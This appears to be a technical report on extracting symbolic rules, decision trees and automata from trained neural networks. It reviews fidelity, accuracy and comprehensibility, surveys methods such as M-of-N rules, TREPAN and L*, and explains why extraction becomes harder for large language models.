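# Extracting symbolic knowledge from large language models: why it is hard and what works at smaller scale

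## What counts as extracting knowledge from a neural network

Knowledge extraction is the task of producing a symbolic description of what a trained neural network has learned. The description may be a set of rules, an automaton, a program, a formula or a list of facts. It counts as symbolic because its notation has a defined meaning and defined rules of inference. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large collection of numbers, which people cannot read as they would written rules. A symbolic description lets people check what the network has learned, correct it and transfer it to other systems.

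Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the subject to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems around neural networks and wrote a routine that extracted rules from a simple network to explain the systems' conclusions. Most later methods also dealt with small networks. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, generate text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. They contain billions of numbers, and researchers disagree about how much knowledge can be extracted from them.

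### Networks, weights and activations

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and each unit has a constant called the bias. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, sums the products, adds the bias and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. In the simplest networks, the function is a step function, which outputs 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. After training, the weights and biases stay the same, while the activations depend on the input.

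During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the difference. This procedure doesn't assign a meaning to any particular unit, so extraction methods have to work with whatever arrangement training produced.

LLMs use the transformer design. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Two kinds of layer usually alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of the information at those positions to the residual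 stream. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a plain network like the one described above) works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

### The forms a description can take

The simplest form is the propositional rule, which connects whole statements that are each true or false. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) gives the example that if Bob likes apples (A) and has one to hand (B), he will probably eat an apple (C), written (A ∧ B) → C. A decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an answer, amounts to a set of such rules, one for each path from the top of the tree to an answer.

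First-order rules have variables, so they also cover objects that nobody listed in advance. *Neurosymbolic AI* (Artur d'Avila Garcez, 2025) uses the rule that "greater than" is transitive: for any objects X, Y and Z of the same type, if X > Y and Y > Z, then X > Z. The rule applies to block towers and numbers of any size.

An automaton is a finite set of states together with a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. It needs only two states to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It starts in the state "even", switches state at every 1 and stays put at every 0, so its final state gives the answer. Programs can also store intermediate results and refer to positions. For example, the program "For each position, output the item at the mirror-image position" reverses a list of any length. The simplest form of symbolic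 knowledge is the triple, a single fact written as subject, relation, object, such as (*Superstition*, sung by, Stevie Wonder). If a second triple names Wonder's mother, two lookups can answer a question about the mother of the singer of *Superstition*.

Ordinary text from a language model does not count as extracted knowledge. As d'Avila Garcez points out, having symbols as input and output does not make an LLM a symbolic system. A model's explanation of its own answer has no fixed rules of inference and may not match the computation that produced the answer. Distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one, is not enough either. D'Avila Garcez regards it as a step in the right direction, but it produces another network that someone has to interpret.

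### When a network encodes a body of knowledge

Anyone who claims that a rule describes a network has to specify what in the network corresponds to the rule's terms. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022) give a general definition of this correspondence in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*. Their aim was to build given knowledge into a network, but extracting knowledge requires the same correspondence.

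Their definition starts with an encoding map, which takes each state of the network (the activations of all its units) to a set of interpretations. An interpretation assigns true or false to each statement of interest. The definition considers only the states that the network keeps returning to after it has settled down or, if the network runs straight from input to output, the input-output pairs. An aggregation function, in practice a union or an intersection, merges the interpretations for those states into a single set. The network is a "neural model" of a body of knowledge if this set is not empty and every interpretation in it makes that knowledge true.

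One of their examples has two units, A and B. Each has a bias of 2, a connection of weight −1 to itself and one of weight −1.5 from the other unit. An activation of 1 means "true" and 0 means "false". When both units are off, each has a total of 2 and switches on. When both are on, each has a total of 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and switches off. When only one is on, the totals are 1 and 0.5, so both are on at the next step. From any starting point, the network ends up alternating between "both on" and "both off", which are exactly the states in which the sentence "A and B are both true or both false" holds.

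Odense and d'Avila Garcez call this network a semantic encoding of the sentence, which is a stronger property than being a neural model of it. In a semantic encoding, anything that holds across all of the network's interpretations must also follow from the sentence. A different network that always settles with both units on is a neural model of the same sentence, since the sentence comes out true, but it is not a semantic encoding. "A is true" also holds of this network and does not follow from the sentence, so the sentence leaves out part of what the network encodes.

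In these examples each unit stands for one statement, so a hundred statements need a hundred units, and a first-order rule about an unlimited range of objects would need an unlimited number. Instead, some units can represent the objects and others the truth of a relation between them. For example, a network might receive two images of handwritten digits and have one output unit for "the first is smaller than the second". Its output for each pair of images gives the truth value of one statement, and its outputs for all possible pairs define the relation for every image it can receive.

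d'Avila Garcez and Odense discuss at length a gap in this definition, which is that if any encoding map is allowed, any network encodes anything. For example, a network with one stable state would encode whatever knowledge we declare that state to stand for. In a less obvious case, a unit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 means true, but computes "or" if 0 means true and 1 means false. d'Avila Garcez and Odense compare the problem to the philosopher John Searle's remark that, under a sufficiently free reading, the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. They propose requiring the map to preserve some structure shared by the network and the logic, but concede that nobody has yet produced general conditions for a map to be relevant to the data.

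This is a minor problem for a classifier's output units, because the task supplies their labels. Units in the middle of a network have no labels, and the framework deliberately leaves them uninterpreted. A method that interprets them has to find an encoding map and justify choosing it over the alternatives.

### Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted description gives the same output as the network. Accuracy, which can be measured for either the description or the network, is the share of inputs on which the output is correct.

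Suppose a network answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A set of rules extracted from it gets 88 right, and the rules and the network give the same answer on 94. The fidelity of the rules is 94 per cent and their accuracy 88 per cent. Because each question has only two possible answers, two wrong answers to it are always the same answer, so the 94 agreements are made up of cases where both are right and cases where both are wrong. That is enough to work out the rest:

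| | Rules right | Rules wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Network wrong | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The rules give different answers from the network on six questions, but they reproduce eight of its ten mistakes, as a good description of this network should.

Fidelity cannot be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone. A network that gets 90 of 100 questions right and rules that get 88 right might agree on as many as 98, if the rules miss the same ten and two more. They might agree on as few as 78, if there is no question that both get wrong. Rules that got all 100 right would have a fidelity of only 90 per cent, because they would disagree with the network wherever it was wrong.

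Zhou pointed out that wherever a network is wrong, the rules extracted from it must either copy the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Several researchers had found that their extracted rules generalised better than the original networks, and raising the fidelity of such rules to 100 per cent would have reduced their accuracy to the network's level. He thought the field had confused the goal of getting an accurate, readable classifier with that of understanding how a trained network works. Fidelity doesn't matter for the first goal, because the network is only a means of getting the classifier. For the second, fidelity is essential and accuracy is irrelevant, and rules that outperform the network are undesirable because they cannot show how it works.

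Zhou considered the readable classifier the main goal. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) emphasized fidelity instead. They complained that many newer explanation methods had stopped measuring it, so an explanation that seemed excellent might not explain the model in question at all. Their argument is stronger when the question is what a network has learned. They mention companies that delete gender and race from their data as a precaution. Other variables can stand in for the deleted ones, so the bias may persist unnoticed, and a description that corrected it without saying so would be useless to anyone looking for it. d'Avila Garcez likewise distinguishes extraction, which tries to make sense of the network, from the much harder task of representing the real world.

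A fidelity figure depends on the inputs used to measure it. If the 100 questions above were a random sample, agreement on 94 of them is compatible with a true rate of roughly 87 to 98 per cent, but only for new questions of the same kind. Suppose a diagnostic network responds to a cough, and the extracted rule uses fever instead. If every test patient has either both symptoms or neither, the rule's fidelity is perfect, yet it fails on the first patient who has a cough and no fever. Exhaustive testing is seldom possible, since even twenty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a million combinations, of which 100 test cases cover about one in ten thousand. Some extraction methods provably produce sound rules, but d'Avila Garcez and Lamb note that soundness normally comes with exponential complexity, so in practice a measured fidelity may be all one can get.

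d'Avila Garcez and Odense also give a more abstract definition, under which a fidelity measure is any score between 0 and 1 that equals 1 exactly when the network is a neural model of the knowledge. One version uses probabilities. If a network gives three statements probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, the knowledge "the first two are true and the third is false" scores 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192. The abstract definition has an awkward consequence: a sentence that is true under every interpretation, such as "A or not A", gets a perfect score on any network that encodes anything at all. A high score has to go with a description that commits itself to something.

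Comprehensibility is a cruder notion than fidelity. Zhou reports that researchers usually measure it by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule. A table listing every possible input with the network's output has perfect fidelity but scores very poorly on this measure. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb grant that a large knowledge base may be no easier to understand as a whole than a large network, but they add that its individual answers are easier to understand because one can follow the chain of rules that led to each.

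### Reading the weights or querying the network

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sorted the methods of its day by how much they use the network's internals. Decompositional methods use the weights and internal units to extract rules for each unit, then combine those rules. Pedagogical methods query the network and use only its outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches.

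Decompositional and pedagogical methods extract the same rules from a small network that Odense and d'Avila Garcez use as an illustration. Input units A and B each feed a hidden unit h through a connection of weight 1, and h feeds an output unit C, also with weight 1. Both h and C have a bias of −1 and a step function. A decompositional method starts with h, which turns on when its total reaches zero. This happens if either input is on, giving the rules "h if A" and "h if B". The same reasoning at the output gives "C if h", and substituting for h leaves "C if A" and "C if B". A pedagogical method ignores h and tests all four combinations of inputs. C stays off only when both inputs are off, which gives the same two rules.

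Pedagogical methods extract rules by querying the network, so they need no access to its weights and work on any kind of network. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and builds a decision tree from the answers. Such methods cannot distinguish between two networks that give the same answers by different means, so the extracted rules describe what a network does but not how. Decompositional methods can show the intermediate steps, but they need internal units whose meaning someone can state. Large networks often lack such units because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

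### The neurosymbolic cycle

The people who have pursued extraction longest mostly want it as part of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The central idea of this field is a cycle in which knowledge passes back and forth between the two. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb compare translating symbols into a network to compiling a program, which turns readable code into a form a machine can run, and they compare extraction to decompiling.

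D'Avila Garcez describes a cycle that begins with extracting a symbolic description from a partly trained network. One then reasons about the description formally by checking it for contradictions, asking what-if questions and letting an expert revise it. Finally, one puts the consolidated knowledge back into a network, ideally a more compact one, and resumes training on new data. He summarizes this as "learn a little, reason a little, repeat". One can reinsert the knowledge by setting the weights directly, which guarantees that it is there at the start, but d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that later training may erase it. The more recent practice is to add a penalty during training whenever the outputs violate the rules, so that training can balance the two when rules and data conflict.

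The promised benefit of extracting rules from a network is extrapolation. A network trained on pairs of digits has seen finitely many images. If someone extracts from it the rule that "greater than" is transitive, reasoning with that rule is correct for any number of objects, and the rule can also help a network that compares towers of blocks. But this guarantees only that the reasoning is valid, not that the rule describes the original network accurately. If the network's comparisons are only roughly transitive, a rule about all X, Y and Z overstates what the network has learned, and every conclusion drawn from the rule about the network inherits the error. d'Avila Garcez accepts this limit by making extrapolation depend on measured fidelity.

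Extraction can add errors of its own. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb discuss networks built as a stack of modules, where one can extract rules from each module and then chain them together. Accuracy may drop further with each module, a sign that the knowledge was less modular than hoped. An LLM has dozens of layers, which nobody designed as separate modules of knowledge.

### The claim about language models

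In December 2025 d'Avila Garcez named extraction as the main bottleneck in applying the cycle at scale. He wrote that extraction from large networks such as LLMs is "a daunting task, if not impossible ...". Multimodal networks, which learn from more than one kind of data, such as text and images, seemed "more viable" to him because one kind can help ground the explanation of the other. Grounding here means tying an internal unit or symbol to something outside the network, such as a set of labelled pictures. He added that this too remains a major challenge.

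We examine that claim in this report. The researcher who makes it has worked on extraction for more than two decades, and he is also arguing for an alternative to ever larger models. He gives no measurements for either part of the claim.

A readable description of a whole LLM, with high fidelity over a broad range of inputs, would refute d'Avila Garcez's claim. A faithful rule for one narrow behaviour would not, because he himself proposes extracting knowledge from small parts of a network while it trains, as an alternative to explaining LLMs. He also blames scale in particular, but if extraction already fails on small transformers, the cause is something other than size, perhaps the way networks store what they learn. The remark about multimodal networks is a comparison, so supporting it takes more than a few successes with images. It would require extracting descriptions from networks of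 similar size, with and without the second kind of data, and measuring fidelity the same way on both.

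## Extracting rules and automata from small networks

Small networks show how well extraction works when scale is not in the way, and where it fails anyway.

### Rules from the weights of a unit

For example, a unit might have three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and fire, or output 1, when 2a + 2b + 2c exceeds 3. One true input gives a total of 2, two give 4 and three give 6, so the unit fires exactly when at least two inputs are true. Written as ordinary conjunctions, this rule is (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c), where ∨ means "or".

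A computer can find these conjunctions by subset search, which *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes as a widely adopted approach. The search tests whether each input alone is enough to make the unit fire, whatever the other inputs are. It then tests each pair, each group of three and so on. Every sufficient group becomes a rule, and the algorithm deletes any rule that a shorter one makes redundant. After doing this for every unit, it combines their rules by substitution. A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ possible groups, which is just over a million for 20 inputs.

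Even a fast search would not help with some units, because the list of rules is itself too long. Suppose a unit fires when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are true. A conjunction that requires fewer than 10 inputs to be true can't guarantee that the unit fires, because the others might all be false. When exactly 10 inputs are true, only a conjunction that requires those 10 covers the case, so each of the 184,756 ways to choose 10 inputs from 20 needs its own conjunction. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, avoided such lists by using M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of N listed conditions hold, so a single rule can describe this unit.

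Trained weights are rarely equal, so Towell and Shavlik's algorithm sorts a unit's connections into groups with similar weights and replaces each weight with its group's average. If the three weights above were 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, averaging them wouldn't change when the unit fires, since any two exceed 3 together and no single one does. Weights of 4, 1 and 1 also average 2, but "at least 2 of 3" would be wrong in two of the eight possible cases, because the unit fires when only a is true and doesn't fire when only b and c are. The first weight therefore needs its own group, and the more groups a unit needs, the less compact its rule becomes.

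Rules also require each input to be clearly on or off. If a and b both have an activation of 0.7 and c is 0, the total is 2.8 and the unit stays off, although a cut-off of 0.5 would count both inputs as true. El Mekkaoui and colleagues report that many methods avoid this problem by treating the activation function as a step function or making it steeper.

### Extracting rules layer by layer

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, applied M-of-N rules to larger convolutional networks that classify images. A convolutional layer passes a small filter over an image, so many units apply the same weights to different patches. Most earlier work that looked inside networks had dealt with only one or a few hidden layers.

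Their method first runs the network on a sample of images and records every activation and predicted label. To describe a unit, it chooses a cut-off above which the unit counts as on. It picks the cut-off with the highest information gain, meaning the one for which knowing whether the unit is on most reduces uncertainty about the network's label. It then chooses a cut-off for each of the unit's inputs in the same way, this time to predict whether the unit is on. An input with a negative weight is negated in the rule.

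The algorithm then sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and considers only rules of the form "at least M of the first N". With n inputs, this leaves roughly n² rules to test instead of an exponential number. This search finds the best M-of-N rule when all combinations of input values can occur, but may miss that rule when inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring parts of an image usually are.

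Each rule R gets a score, and the algorithm returns the rule with the lowest one:

L(R) = E(R) + βC(R)

E(R) is the share of test cases in which the rule and the unit differ, so it equals one minus the rule's fidelity to that unit. C(R) is the rule's complexity, and β is the weight on complexity. To calculate C(R), Odense and d'Avila Garcez write the rule out as ordinary conjunctions and count the conditions, which gives M times the number of ways to choose M items from N. They then divide the logarithm of this count by the logarithm of the largest possible count, so that complexity runs from 0 to 1. The rule "at least 10 of 20" has 1,847,560 conditions, the maximum for twenty inputs, so its complexity is 1. The measure doesn't account for how briefly an M-of-N rule can be written, so some rules with very high complexity scores are easy to read.

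One example is a unit in the first layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothing. With a low β, the best rule required at least 5 of 13 conditions. A mild penalty on complexity reduced this to 3 of 4, and a heavy one to a single condition. The paper gives the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but its table of results implies that such figures are fractions mislabelled as percentages, in which case the rules differed from the unit about 2.5%, 4.3% and 13% of the time.

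For the main comparison, Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained three networks of the same design to recognise handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a third layer of 128 units and a final softmax layer, which turns its totals into a probability for each digit. The first network used ReLU units, which output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The second used tanh units, which convert the total to a value between −1 and 1. For the third, they trained the first three layers as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and then added the final layer. They tested each layer's rules on the actual activations of the layer below, so errors in one layer could not spread to the next.

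In the ReLU and tanh networks, only the final layer had rules that were both short and faithful. In the first two layers, the rules had similar errors in both networks, but the tanh network's could be much simpler for the same error. The third layer's rules were much worse. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think this is because many of the layer's inputs have too little effect individually to be included in a rule but a large effect together. The autoencoder had simpler rules in its third layer than the other two networks, but in its final layer no rule of any complexity was accurate. The paper's abstract still lists autoencoders among the networks whose final layer is highly explainable.

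They repeated the test on the final layers of two more networks, one for photographs of faces and one for clothing:

| Images | Complexity, β = 0 | Fidelity, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0.1 | Fidelity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Digits | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothing | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

A small penalty removed most of the complexity from the digit and clothing rules and lowered fidelity by less than one percentage point. However, if the unit for the digit 7 is on only for sevens, it is off for about nine images in ten, so the empty rule "never" already has a fidelity of about 90 per cent. The extracted rules remove most of the remaining error, but the improvement over this baseline is smaller than it seems from the 98.7 per cent figure alone.

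The poor results inside the networks might come from the search rather than the networks. To check this, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their search on small networks with CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best possible list of rules within set limits. In the first layer of a network that rates cars, CORELS reached 93.4 per cent and their search 90.3 per cent at similar complexity. In the second layer, the figures were about 99 and 98.4 per cent. Their search therefore loses a few points, at least in networks this small. CORELS ran out of memory on a network with only 25 hidden units, so the question remains open for larger networks. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tentatively conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way of explaining a network's internal logic.

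Odense and d'Avila Garcez also tested the digit rules on 1,000 adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The network got all 1,000 wrong, while the most complex rules got 376 right. They present this as possible evidence of robustness. But these rules disagreed with the network on those 376 images, so their fidelity to the network on this set was at most 62.4 per cent.

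### Decision trees from queries

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN takes a trained network, its training examples and a limit on tree size, and builds a decision tree. An ordinary tree-building program has only the examples. It picks the test that best separates the classes, divides the examples by the result and repeats the process on each branch. Each split leaves fewer examples for choosing the next test. If the program starts with 800 examples and splits them evenly five times, it has only 25 on each branch for choosing the sixth test.

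TREPAN can create more training examples because the network can label any input. Before choosing a test for a branch, it checks how many examples have reached that point. If there are too few, it generates artificial inputs that satisfy every test on the path so far, drawing their values from a statistical model of the training data, and labels them with the network. Tests near the bottom of the tree can therefore be based on as many examples as tests near the top.

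The tests can be M-of-N conditions. One such test can reproduce the unit that fires when at least 10 of 20 inputs are true. A tree that tested one input at a time would need at least 184,756 end points to do the same, for the same reason that the list of conjunctions is so long.

TREPAN extends the tree where it expects to gain the most fidelity. It scores each open branch by multiplying the estimated share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which the tree differs from the network. A branch that receives 30 per cent of inputs and differs on 10 per cent of them scores 0.03, so TREPAN extends it before a branch that receives 5 per cent and differs on 40 per cent, which scores 0.02. Growth stops when the tree reaches its size limit or when nearly all the inputs in each branch belong to one class.

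Craven and Shavlik reported that the trees were accurate, readable and highly faithful to their networks. They measured this on held-out examples from the same data sets, so the result holds only for inputs of that kind.

One can also try to prove a rule instead of sampling it. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe Thrun's validity interval analysis, an algorithm that passes a rule's conditions through the network as ranges of values. For the unit that fires when 2a + 2b + 2c exceeds 3, the rule "if a and b, the unit fires" fixes a and b at 1 and leaves c anywhere between 0 and 1. The total then lies between 4 and 6, so the rule holds for every value of c. In a network with several layers, the algorithm uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to compute the range at each unit. These ranges can be wider than the true ones, so the check may fail to confirm a rule that is true.

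Trees can also describe the inside of a network. DeepRED, an algorithm for networks with several hidden layers, fits trees that predict each layer's units from the layer below, then merges the resulting rules into rules that use only the network's inputs. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, its running time can grow exponentially with the network's depth and the amount of training data. A later algorithm, ECLAIRE, is designed to avoid that growth.

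### Automata from recurrent networks

Rules and trees suit inputs of a fixed size, but a recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries its state, a vector of activations, from each step to the next. If the network accepts some strings and rejects others, a finite automaton is the natural way to describe it. The sets of strings that finite automata can recognise are called regular languages.

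In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns the automaton for an unknown regular language from two kinds of query. In a membership query, the algorithm submits a string and receives an answer on whether it belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, it submits a complete automaton and receives either a confirmation or a counterexample, which is a string on which the automaton is wrong. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used a trained network to answer both kinds of query in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018).

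Suppose a network accepts a string of 0s and 1s when the number of 1s is divisible by three. L* begins with the empty string, which the network accepts. The network also accepts "0" but rejects "1", so the automaton needs at least two states. The network rejects "10" and "11" too. The simplest automaton that fits these answers therefore accepts strings with no 1s and rejects all others. An equivalence query returns the counterexample "111", which the network accepts.

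L* now has to find out which strings it has wrongly treated as equivalent. The strings "1" and "11" looked the same, because the network rejects both. Adding a further 1 separates them, since the network rejects "11" and accepts "111". L* therefore records the answer for each string both alone and with an extra 1:

| String so far | Alone | With a further 1 |
|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | reject |
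| 1 | reject | reject |
| 11 | reject | accept |
| 111 | accept | reject |

The rows for the empty string and "111" are identical, so both strings lead to the same state. The three different rows give three states, one for each remainder on division by three, and the next equivalence query confirms the automaton. Every counterexample adds at least one state, and L* never creates more states than the smallest correct automaton has. If that automaton has n states, L* therefore needs at most n equivalence queries.

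Answering a membership query only requires running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are hard because no finite number of test strings can confirm that an automaton matches the network on every string, and the network's state is a vector that can take an enormous number of values.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav deal with this by dividing the space of possible state vectors into a few large regions. Treating each region as a single state gives a second, rough automaton, which they explore alongside the one that L* proposes. Sometimes two strings end in the same region but in different states of the proposed automaton. There must then be an ending that makes the proposed automaton accept one string and reject the other, so they add this ending to both strings and run the network on the results. If the network's answer differs from the proposed automaton's for either string, L* has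 its counterexample. If both answers match, the region contains states that the network treats differently, and the algorithm splits the region.

The search ends when no disagreements remain or time runs out. Confirmation thus means the automaton matches the current regions, which may be too coarse to reveal an error. The method is eclectic because it uses both the network's internal states and its answers. The paper introducing it reports accurate automata even from networks with large state vectors.

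Many languages are not regular. The standard example is balanced brackets, where every opening bracket has a matching closing one. To recognise them, a system must remember how many brackets are open, and that number has no upper limit. An automaton with ten states can't keep the eleven counts from 0 to 10 separate, so at least two of them must lead to the same state. It then gives the same answer for both counts whatever follows, although they need different numbers of closing brackets.

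L* can't reach a final answer for such a language. Each counterexample leads to a larger automaton that counts to a greater depth, and a deeper string will refute that one too. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted such automata from networks they had trained on balanced brackets. An automaton that handles brackets up to depth three needs five states, four to track how many brackets are open and one for strings that are already wrong. It describes the network correctly on shallow strings but doesn't express the general rule. A program with a counter could express it in a few lines, and researchers have since recovered whole programs from small transformers.

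A real network may not have learned the general rule either. Its numbers have limited precision, and it is trained on only finitely many strings. The search for counterexamples during extraction can reveal this. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav found short strings that a network misclassified even though it had made no mistakes on its training and test sets.

### Networks built so that rules can be read off

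Some researchers avoid having to interpret arbitrary weights by constraining the network during training. In *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023) used units that take 1 as true and −1 as false. The bias of an "and" unit is its largest absolute weight minus the sum of its absolute weights. With three weights of 6, the bias is 6 − 18 = −12. If all three inputs are true, the weighted inputs plus the bias equal 18 − 12 = 6, which counts as true. If one input is false, they equal 6 − 12 = −6, which counts as false. Reversing the sign of the bias turns the unit into an "or".

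After training, Baugh and colleagues remove weights that hardly affect performance, retrain the rest and set every weight above a chosen threshold to 6 or −6. They can then read the rules from the connections. On a task with 200 species of bird, their networks classified about as well as ordinary ones, while FastLAS, a program that learns rules without a network, failed. The inputs were attributes that people had noted for each bird, so the network didn't have to find concepts in the pictures. The rules describe the edited network and may not accurately describe the network as it was before editing.

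Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, goes further, seeking networks that are identical to a formula. Łukasiewicz logic allows any truth value from 0 to 1. "Not x" is 1 − x, "x and y" is x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and "x or y" is x + y, or 1 if that is more than 1. A unit that adds up its inputs and cuts off the result at 0 and 1 can compute these operations exactly.

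The weights must all be −1, 0 or 1, and the bias must have one of two values. Suppose a unit has p weights of 1 and n weights of −1. If its bias is 1 − p, it computes "and" over its inputs, negating those with negative weights. If its bias is n, it computes "or" over them, with the same negations. If every unit has such values, one can write down a formula for the whole network, and the formula's fidelity is 100 per cent by construction.

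The "at least 2 of 3" unit shows how narrow this condition is. With weights of 1, it needs a bias of −1, whereas "and" requires −2 and "or" requires 0. Leandro's procedure splits such units into units with two inputs and keeps the closest version. Here the candidates are "(a or b) and c", "(a and b) or c" and the same formulas with the letters swapped. Each is wrong for one of the eight combinations of true and false inputs, so the result is again an approximation.

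Training has to bring the weights to whole numbers, which Leandro calls crystallization. He compared three ways to do this on six small data sets. Two crystallized the network every time, but the units they produced often had neither of the required forms. The third was less reliable, but it yielded the only formula in the study that needed no approximation.

That formula came from MONK-3, an artificial task in which a program learns to classify simple robots from 122 training examples. The formula has the form "neither this body shape nor this jacket colour" and classified 97.2 per cent of the 432 test robots correctly. It came from one of ten trials, whose average accuracy was 71.4 per cent. Leandro attributes the formula's remaining errors to mislabelled examples. The task's original definition, which Thrun and colleagues published in 1991, suggests a different reason. Under that definition,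 a robot qualifies if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue, or if it has a green jacket and a sword. Leandro's formula has no counterpart to the second clause, which adds exactly 12 of the 432 robots, or 2.8 per cent. The formula can thus describe the network perfectly and still leave out part of the task.

Leandro also reports a formula for diagnosing heart disease that uses five of 22 measurements and is right for 85 per cent of test patients. This is hard to reconcile with his summary table, where all ten trials of the same training method on that data set score 60 per cent. When he trained networks on truth tables from two known formulas, the best method recovered one formula exactly in one of ten trials and the other in five of ten.

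The approach has further restrictions, most of which Leandro states himself. It covers only yes-or-no classification and rules without variables. The training method that produced the exact formula becomes impractical for very large networks, and a data set with 111 inputs already required an approximation. Adding shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it allows deeper networks, but while the unit at the end of each shortcut is always a readable "and" or "or", the bypassed layer may not be readable. The most important restriction is that the method works only on networks trained for the purpose, so it can't be used to read a network trained in the usual way.

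### Which networks the field has studied

Systematic reviews confirm that most of this work concerns small networks. El Mekkaoui and colleagues selected 89 papers with 81 distinct methods for feedforward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output. The first dates from 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, and interest then fell until the recent revival of work on explaining networks. Most of the methods are designed for networks with at most three hidden layers, and all but three are meant to describe the whole network rather than a single decision.

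In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2024), Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues found 132 works on extraction. They included other kinds of opaque model as well as neural networks and accepted readable text as an output, so their total is not comparable with the 81. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano published in July 2026, covers only deep learning research from January 2017 to June 2025. Of its 273 studies, 79 extract knowledge from a trained network. The other 194 put symbolic knowledge into a network during training or build symbolic reasoning into its design. Work of those kinds has accelerated since 2020, while extraction has levelled off.

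Stan and colleagues list recurring weaknesses of the extracted descriptions. Small rule sets miss unusual cases, and larger ones become unreadable. Trees grow deep when they have to match a network closely, and small changes in the data can alter their structure. Even small networks can have such problems, as Odense and d'Avila Garcez's experiment showed with a third layer of 128 units.

For deep networks, El Mekkaoui and colleagues recommend pedagogical methods such as TREPAN, but they warn that the results are approximations and may not fully describe the network's behaviour. They doubt that single units stand for meaningful concepts, since networks tend to spread each concept over many units.

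## Why extraction gets harder as networks grow

D'Avila Garcez attributes the difficulty of extracting knowledge from LLMs to their "sheer scale", which causes several distinct problems. Finding a description takes more time, features overlap, and the description itself is longer. A skill that looks simple in the model's behavior may not come from a single rule, and a description with more steps has more chances to contain an error. Some of these problems already affect networks with only a few units.

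### The time the search takes

Each input added to a unit doubles the number of groups that subset search has to test. Complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, suggests that no method can always avoid this growth. For problems classed as NP-hard, nobody has found an algorithm whose running time always stays below some fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Zhou cites a 1996 result by Golea that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases. The same result covers extracting rules directly from the data, so the network is not the only source of the difficulty.

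A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Given a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", we can build a network with one hidden unit per clause, which turns on when that clause is true, and an output unit that turns on when every hidden unit is on. The short description "the output never turns on" is correct only if no combination of true and false values for the variables makes all the clauses true at once. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is NP-hard. The problem is this hard even though the network has only one hidden layer and all its weights are known.

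The same problem arises when checking an existing set of rules. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) covers rules of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one". A set of rules should be consistent, meaning that they don't conflict, and exhaustive, meaning that every input falls under at least one of them. For networks with ReLU units, testing for these properties is at least as hard as testing whether a single rule holds. If the conditions can combine linear inequalities, such as 2a + b > 3, with "and" and "or", the tests are co-NP-hard. Confirming that a rule or property holds means ruling out every possible counterexample, although a single one is enough to refute it.

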